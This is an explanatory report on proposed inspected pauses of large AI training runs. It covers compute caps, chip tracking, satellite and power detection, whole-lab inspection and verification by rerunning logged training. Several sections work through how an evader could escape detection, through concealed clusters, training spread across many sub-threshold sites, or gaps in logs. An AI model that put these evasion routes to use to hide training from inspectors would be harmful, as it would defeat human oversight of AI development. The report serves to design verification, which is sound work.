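# Inspected pauses on large AI training runs, and what happens when inspectors are shut out

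## What would an inspected pause on AI training forbid?

An inspected pause on AI training is an agreement to stop the largest computations that produce new AI models and to let outsiders check that they have stopped. Nobody has put one into effect. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several, mostly as agreements between states, with limits on the size of a computation that differ by a factor of a thousand.

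An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or substantially changes them. The first large stage, pre-training, adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text, images or other bulk data well. Later stages, together called post-training, adjust them further for narrower skills, such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

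The drafts would restrict training and mostly leave inference alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, is the strictest of them, but it would still let people keep using today's models. A ban on training comes too late once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm through inference alone, or that can automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control inference as well, by more invasive means.

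Researchers usually measure a training run's size in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations it uses, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from the speed of the hardware, which engineers give in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Developers wire thousands of specialised AI chips into a cluster that works on one run, and house the cluster in a data centre. Because chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts.

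A pause forbids a class of training runs for a time, while a cap forbids runs above a stated size and may have no end date. The drafts blur the two, because a pause on "the largest runs" needs a size threshold to define them. Al Ramiah and colleagues call their scheme a "Compute Pause Button" and describe a temporary halt above a threshold. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers have a record of solving the problem of keeping advanced AI under control. An inspector's job is much the same under a pause or a cap, which is to establish whether anyone has done a training run above the limit. A pause on all training would change that job, because the inspector would have to recognise training but not measure its size.

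### The proposed limits

Al Ramiah and colleagues give two reasons for limiting computation, even though the worry is about what models can do. Tests of dangerous abilities cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, and a regulator can measure computation before the model exists. They admit that computation is an indirect proxy. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and conclude that the limit should be low.

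Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in only four; the rest cover verification methods and leave the limit open. Two of the four are the drafts already mentioned, and the other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025. The figures for the 2025 papers come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

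| Proposal | Bans runs above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
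| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

The threshold in the second row is less strict than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues, when discussing thresholds, cite 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, and crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. But Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a strict limit, and Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, presumably knows what he and his colleagues intended.

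The two lower caps lie below runs that developers have already completed. Scher and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, four and five times their limit. Neither was the largest model of its day. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of training runs, has put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the 10²⁵ limit. It has put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, half the 10²⁷ limit. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a later run has exceeded 10²⁷.

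These are therefore different policies. Under the 10²⁴ cap, developers could keep their existing models but could not train similar ones again, except perhaps by more efficient methods. Under a cap of 10²⁷, every run in the last paragraph would be legal, though the two largest would need a licence. The higher cap is closer to a limit on growth than to a pause in the ordinary sense.

Any fixed limit on computation also becomes less effective over time, because researchers find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than Epoch's figure for GPT-4. The average rate can mislead, because progress is uneven. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer architecture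 on which language models rest, brought a sevenfold saving.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would address this by having experts meet regularly to lower the threshold, using broad tests of ability to see how much less computation a given level of performance now takes. MIRI's draft goes further by banning research that advances general AI or endangers verification, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. For medium-sized permitted runs, inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved methods, because a novel algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and his colleagues expect the ban to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea but is necessary here. Whether one agrees depends largely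 on how long the pause is meant to last. A threefold drop in the computation needed is tolerable over one year, but repeated every year for ten years it becomes a drop by a factor of about 59,000.

### From chips to training time

An inspector in a data centre sees chips, and the limits are mostly in FLOP, so the one has to be turned into the other. At its rated speed an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs fall well short of that, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. With 40% utilisation, a reasonable working assumption, one H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and

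training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

Sixteen H100s together deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years. Ten thousand H100s would take 2.5 × 10⁵ seconds, or about three days.

| H100s in the cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |
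| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

These are rough figures. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which newer methods allow, would cut the times roughly in half, and poor connections between chips would lengthen them.

MIRI's 16-chip rule covers equipment that cost only about $500,000 in 2025. The low limit makes sense because a violator could run roughly 16 chips for years without reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, while a hundred would reach it within a year. Even 16 H100s, though, can reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days.

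In *A Narrow Path*, the limit on speed is much tighter than the limit on total computation. A cluster rated at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, would need eight years to use the permitted 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow the same run to finish in under ten months.

The table also gives a rough idea of breakout time, the time a party needs to finish the forbidden activity once it stops complying. The strictest cap is the one a violator can break soonest. An owner of 10,000 H100s who expelled the inspectors on a Monday could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by Thursday, assuming the data and software were ready. That run would be smaller than DeepSeek-R1's, so the breach might not be catastrophic, but the owner could keep training. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that breakout is too quick if the chips still exist. If the signatories destroyed the chips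 and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues don't go that far because it would also end the safe uses, and they rely instead on verification and the will to enforce. Allowing chips that can only perform inference would be a middle option.

### Inspection and exclusion

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing such limits into keeping known chips to permitted uses, tracking newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding unreported chips. Inspectors have a role in all three tasks, and seven of the eight proposals would send them on site. Aguirre's proposal instead relies on prior approval, cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained, and switches that can disable the chips.

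A routine inspection is a visit to a declared facility, one that the inspected party has reported. Inspectors may come at intervals or stay permanently, and they can leave cameras and seals in place between visits. Their aim is to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what is at the site. If the record breaks, they must count everything again, and they may never learn what happened in the gap. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site, declared or not, where inspectors suspect a violation. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections. Workload verification means checking what computation the chips have performed, which inspectors can do in person or through instruments.

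All of these depend on access, which the inspected party can take away. Exclusion is any act that does this. The party may object to a particular inspector, close one building, remove a camera, withhold the records needed to interpret the camera's footage, or expel all the inspectors. The smaller acts are harder to judge because a party with nothing to hide may also commit them, yet a single missing camera can break the record as surely as an expulsion.

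Inspection can mean two different arrangements. In the first, a state, or an international body acting for several, examines computing in another state. Both sides have consented by treaty, and neither has authority over the other. If the host makes the foreign policy decision to expel the inspectors, the inspecting side can only protest, impose sanctions or take harsher action. In the second, an outside auditor examines an AI company. A government can compel the company to cooperate if the law provides for that, but the company often chooses and pays the auditor. Without such a law, the company may end the arrangement when it likes, and dismissing the auditor may amount to no more than letting a contract lapse.

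A pause between states would probably require governments to inspect their own companies as well as each other, since companies own most of the clusters in question and a government can hardly vouch for training runs it does not know about. The drafting on this point is still at an early stage. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and they discuss how to detect a violation but not how to respond to one.

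### The politics in late 2026

Calls for a pause predate these drafts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable but gave no method of verification. The leading laboratories kept training. Two more calls for a slowdown came in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay whose proposals included embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has urged her colleagues to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence",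 the Trump administration's name for AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September as part of wider trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. At their summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents added a channel for warnings about AI incidents and planned another round for November, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted by Russian state media in Sputnik's *US, China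 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such testing falls well short of inspecting a model's training, though nothing else on the published agenda comes closer.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would surely include an international inspectorate.

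By late November 2026, no government had publicly accepted foreign inspection of its AI training, and neither Washington nor Beijing had announced a cap for inspectors to check. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported that the two sides had confirmed another round of talks for 27 November. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little more than a system for incident notifications. One of them, Paul Triolo, said even this would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations could bear.

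## Can inspectors find a large cluster that nobody has declared?

A state that joined a pause would first declare its data centres, and inspectors would then have to check that the list was complete. Their chance of finding a missing cluster depends mostly on its size. Outsiders can probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide it. They would probably miss a cluster of 100, which is still enough to exceed the lowest proposed cap within a year.

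Inspectors would first count the chips that factories have made and trace where they went. They would then look for buildings that could hold the missing chips, check how much electricity those buildings use, listen to insiders, and finally ask to go in.

### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to count than AI data centres because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these plants could register each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the signatories would halt production there. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret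 factory for such chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex.

Chips that have already been sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and letting foreign inspectors spot-check samples of them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests using customs data, which might show a surge of imports that declared facilities don't account for, and bank reports of unusually large hardware purchases.

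Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, in a public tally based on records alone, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very loose, because a million chips could be split among a hundred clusters of 10,000. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the 1.1 million chips attributed to China would be an obvious place for American inspectors to start.

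Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has located the facilities that hold only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. It was looking for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so most of the other 85% are chips it hasn't searched for rather than chips somebody has hidden. But some will be hard to find. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that no news report or database mentions the most obscure sites, and that the many centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of computing.

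Inspectors could also use signals from chips to check their location. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), MIRI researcher Robi Rahman rates a chip registry with such checks as highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states. Rahman also notes that today's chips lack the mechanism, and that manufacturers cannot add it to many of them afterwards. Inspectors would depend on paperwork to trace those chips for as long as they remain useful.

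### Cooling equipment and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to shed about 10 MW of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that operators at this scale use rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, although the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with rows of them looks unusual.

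At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside, and nothing visible from above distinguishes it.

The claim that satellites can find sites above 10 MW rests on a single open-source analysis, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. We also can't tell from the classifier's success on known data centres how many ordinary buildings it would flag by mistake, which matters a great deal in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the reliance on one study, and add that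 more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

Analysts who work with satellite images are more cautious about using them to find new sites. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst followed two sites whose locations were already public. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, but images showed it still unfinished that August. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Epoch's method of counting cooling units gave a capacity of 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The analyst concluded that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centres from scratch. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*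 (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared images may help a little, because a building full of working chips stays at nearly the same temperature day and night.

Electricity records offer a separate check. A data centre draws a high, flat load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many sites share this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and smelters, paper mills and the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States also have flat loads. Smaller clusters are harder to pick out, because 100 H100-equivalents draw 0.1 MW, as do millions of ordinary businesses. Electricity records are therefore most useful alongside images, because the two together can reveal a building that looks ordinary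 but uses a surprising amount of power.

All of this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. A state that wanted to hide a site could disguise it, put it underground or generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is deliberately hiding sites, nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Vibration sensors can help confirm an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are no use for searching.

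### Informants, visits and consent

Human sources may be better evidence than satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. It lists satellite images among less robust supplements. The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, but the paper calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

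Rewards for informants could follow American securities law, which gives them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. Wasil and colleagues cite three informants who shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay for reports of illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorised training. He expects such programmes to work well against companies but badly against governments, which can keep their staff away from foreigners. Wasil and colleagues suggest that regular face-to-face interviews might overcome this, but the government would have to allow them.

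These methods differ politically in whether they require consent, and Wasil and colleagues sort them by whether a country can use them alone or needs access from the country it suspects.

| Step | Does it need the suspected state's consent? |
|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories | Only if the factories are on its territory |
| Sales, customs and bank records | Not for records held abroad |
| Satellite images | No |
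| Aircraft and drones | Yes, to enter its airspace |
| Electricity records | Usually, unless spies obtain them |
| Whistleblowers | No, though the state can make contact hard |
| Challenge inspection | Yes, in the treaty and again on the day |

Methods that don't need a state's consent mostly give grounds for suspicion rather than proof. A photograph of cooling towers shows that a building gives off a lot of heat, and a gap in the sales records shows that chips are missing. Inspectors usually have to go inside to find out whether the missing chips are there, and the state can refuse to let them in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation and presume that a state which refuses is hiding something, as happens in nuclear inspection.

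### What a missed cluster could train

Suppose the search misses a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 30-day month and 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year. The last column below gives the smallest cluster that could reach each cap within a year, calculated at the same utilisation.

| Cap | Missed cluster after a month | After a year | Smallest cluster that reaches the cap in a year |
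|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 10 times the cap | 126 times the cap | about 80 H100s |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | just over the cap | 13 times the cap | about 800 H100s |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 1% of the cap | 13% of the cap | about 80,000 H100s |

By Epoch's estimates, the missed cluster could match GPT-4's training run in about two months, but would need four years for Grok 4's.

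Remote detection works fairly well for the highest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer who wanted to pass it within a year would need a site of about 80 MW, eight times the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a cluster of that size, about 80,000 H100s, could be deliberately concealed. Satellites can't find the small sites that would be enough to break the lower caps. To enforce a cap of 10²⁵, inspectors would have to notice a site that draws less than one megawatt, and for 10²⁴, one that fits in a container.

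MIRI's draft therefore relies on counting chips, and aims to gather nearly all of them into monitored buildings. But 80 chips are 0.0004% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's tally, and an inventory of that size, partly reconstructed from old sales records, is very unlikely to be accurate to within 80 chips. An inventory that missed 0.4% of the chips would leave out about 80,000, enough for a single owner to reach the 10²⁷ cap in a year.

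### Better algorithms shrink the target

These sizes hold for today's training methods. As algorithms improve, the signatories would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

Rahman also uses a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over four, with the length of the run unchanged. Training that now needs a site visible to satellites would then fit in a shipping container. Rahman assumes that efficiency would grow by 50% a year if a treaty restricted AI research, a figure chosen after corresponding with the team that drafted MIRI's agreement. At that rate, the number of chips needed would take nearly six years to fall to 1,000 and more than eleven to fall to 100. Nobody has tried a ban on AI research, so the 50% is a guess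 about how well one would work. If the guess is right, the ban would keep a given cap enforceable for nearly three times as long.

Slower progress has a side effect that favours the evader. Normally it makes little sense to spend years on one training run, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. Rahman borrows a formula from Epoch for the longest run worth starting:

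T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency, and spending on training. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Under the treaty, with hardware improving by 6% a year, software improving by 50% and spending growing by 3%, T would be 740 days. A successful pause would therefore make it worthwhile to run a small cluster for two years, and inspectors are least likely to see small clusters. But the evader would also have to keep the secret for two years, which gives informants more time to come forward.

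### Training spread over many small sites

In an ordinary training run the chips exchange updates after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods need far less communication. The best-known family, DiLoCo, gives each site a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each copy trains alone for a number of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. Rahman calculates that with strong compression 100 megabits per second is enough, which is slower than the average American home's download speed. The copies drift apart between averages, which wastes computation, and the waste grows with the number of sites.

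Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, in which a developer links several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many volunteers contribute their machines. A secret run would more likely be distributed, because volunteers are hard to keep quiet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run across clusters to splitting bank deposits so that each stays below the reporting limit. The same paper warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

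It may already be possible to exceed the lower caps on training using only sites too small to require registration. MIRI's draft requires registration for sites with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman built a simulator to find the cheapest way past various thresholds when every site stays within that limit and the run lasts up to 740 days.

| Computation reached | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in a well-planned central run |
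|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first row slightly overshoots its target. The last column corrects for the effect of limited memory. A small site can hold only a small model, so the evader has to train it on far more data than is efficient, which wastes much of the computation. The largest run exceeds the efficient amount of data by a factor of 51. After the correction, almost four billion dollars buys roughly the equivalent of GPT-4's training run, although 2026 methods would produce a better model than GPT-4. Rahman concludes that distributed training can match current frontier models, but his own correction makes that hard to accept. He considers the correction too harsh for moderate excesses, but a factor of 51 is too large for that objection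 to apply.

The evidence is stronger for the small runs than for the large ones. The biggest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of MIRI's cap, so reaching 10²⁴ with two sites requires little extrapolation. Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them by a factor of up to 250. He acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶. He also says that six-month runs would still pass the thresholds by wide margins, but the 34-site network needs the full two years to reach 10²⁵, so the evader would need at least four times the hardware to finish in six months.

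Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would hardly help, because most of it is encrypted and each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can carry. He recommends chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers, challenge inspections and a limit on memory as well as speed. MIRI has added the memory limit to its draft, which would require anyone with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) reported that this limit nearly doubles an evader's costs. Rahman's later paper estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more and need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality. The limit doesn't affect the cheapest way to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, which uses two sites that are already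 within it.

MIRI also argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that some of the technicians would surely talk. This is persuasive for very large runs. Even the 4,706 sites in Rahman's table would contain 75,000 chips and need a sizeable workforce, and the purchases alone would be hard to hide from financial investigators. The argument is less persuasive for a network of two sites with 32 chips in total, which would cost less than many houses in San Francisco and need only a handful of people.

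Inspectors who found one site might discover evidence there that led them to the others. But the latest distributed methods keep training when a site drops out, so Rahman advises inspecting the whole suspected network at once. The host would have to let inspectors into dozens of buildings before they had proof of a violation at any of them.

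## Can inspectors tell what a declared data centre is computing?

Inspectors let into a data centre can't see what it is computing, because racks training a forbidden model look like racks running a model for customers. To tell them apart, inspectors need the owner's records, instruments on the machines, or both.

In late 2026, inspectors could confirm with high confidence that a declared data centre was switched off. They could also learn a lot about a working one from its owner's logs, provided the owner had left nothing important out. Instruments that would detect such omissions are still at the pilot, laboratory or design stage.

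### Switching the chips off

The simplest way to prove that chips aren't training is to cut off their electricity. Inspectors would disconnect the supply, seal the switches, install a meter and cameras, and return to check the seals. They would need to enter the building but not to see any software, models or data.

The chips have to be off, because idle chips still draw power. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, drawing between 63 and 96 watts. Ten thousand of them would draw 0.6 to 1 megawatt, and inspectors would have to argue about what each small change in the reading meant. If the chips are supposed to be off, any sustained load needs an explanation.

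*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the finer verification tools aren't ready. David, a self-described non-expert, sees those tools as the way to turn the data centres back on. A shutdown would also stop inference, which most of the draft agreements would allow. The prediction of a shutdown may be too pessimistic, since two governments could accept weaker assurance from human inspectors and company records and leave the chips running.

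Remote switches might one day replace the seals. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China under which chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt their work at any time. Baker and colleagues are wary of tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Letting one government act alone, as Plan A would, makes the threat more credible but also lets each side disrupt the other's economy.

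### Inspectors inside the company

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies, which it calls whole-lab inspection. The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, and could question staff. They could also read, but not change, the company's internal messages, work logs, code and telemetry (automatic records of machine use).

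Companies already log the jobs that staff submit to a cluster, to track costs and keep a history of their research, so an inspector would mainly need permission to read the logs. There would be far too many for people to read in full, and the commentary suggests that AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust, could search them for possible violations and pass those to a person. The company's own agents would be a poor choice, because the company being inspected controls them.

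Whole-lab inspection could enforce rules that depend on what a computation is for. If an agreement forbade AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors could check whether each of the jobs that use the most computing is research into stronger models. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and prevent them from starting training runs. For post-training, they could read the training data to see which skills it targets, and test the model before and after. An agreement might then allow training that makes a model harder to misuse as long as its general abilities barely improve, a rule that no instrument on a chip could apply.

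The commentary claims that an unapproved training run would be about as easy to spot as a plane leaving a runway without clearance. That is plausible for a run that occupies most of a cluster for weeks. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed cap, would take 100,000 H100s about seven hours, and an inspector reading a sample of the logs could well miss it.

The method also assumes that the logs are complete. A company acting alone would find it hard to keep a large project out of its own systems, because so many engineers depend on them. A government that wanted to cheat could instead put the project in a separate organisation with its own staff and chips. AI Frontiers relies on chip counts to rule that out, but these are far too coarse to detect breaches of the lower caps. Another objection is that the method could expose trade secrets. The commentary's answer is that rival states can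 already steal most of them.

The main advantage of whole-lab inspection is that it needs no new technology. The commentary says governments could introduce it quickly in their own countries after a political shock. No government has yet sent inspectors into another country's AI companies, so nobody knows how much inspectors would notice.

Lifland (2026) proposes a narrower use of similar records in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Each company would regularly report how it divides its computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every limit short of switching chips off depends on these audited reports. This includes rules that don't mention computing, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally,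 because the company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which a company logs every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used and details such as the type of work, the model and the user. In their example, research into stronger models takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. They consider the basic version of the system too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

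A 6% error would be tolerable for a rule expressed in percentages, but much less so for a low cap. If it meant 6% of a fleet of 100,000 H100s could do undisclosed work, those 6,000 chips could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. That is 8% of the highest proposed cap and 76 times the lowest.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

A log is only the owner's claim, but inspectors can test it by repeating some of the work. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for training runs. During the run, the developer periodically saves a snapshot of the model's parameters, along with the data, code and settings used since the last one. The developer also gives inspectors a cryptographic hash of each snapshot, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Inspectors later pick a segment between two snapshots, load the first on a computer they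 trust, repeat the recorded steps, and compare the result with the second snapshot. A match is good evidence that the recorded work produced the recorded model.

Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose that a share f of the segments is false, meaning that the chips did something other than what the record claims. The chance that a randomly chosen segment is genuine is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them are all genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

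P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors rerun 300, the chance that they rerun at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In general, if a fraction f of the segments is false, it takes about 3 ÷ f reruns to reach 95%, which is 30 when a tenth are false and 3,000 when a thousandth are. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

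A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, recorded as something else, would fill about 0.8% of the year's record, and inspectors would need to rerun roughly 380 segments of that record for a 95% chance of catching it. If each segment covered one minute of the whole data centre's work, a trusted cluster of 100 H100s would take 100 minutes to rerun one segment and 26 days to rerun them all, assuming the model fitted in the trusted cluster's memory.

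In a data centre ten times larger, the same forbidden run would make up a tenth as much of the record. Inspectors would need to rerun ten times as many segments, each containing ten times as much work, which would keep the same trusted cluster busy for more than seven years. They could build a larger trusted cluster or use shorter segments, but with shorter segments the developer would have to store more snapshots.

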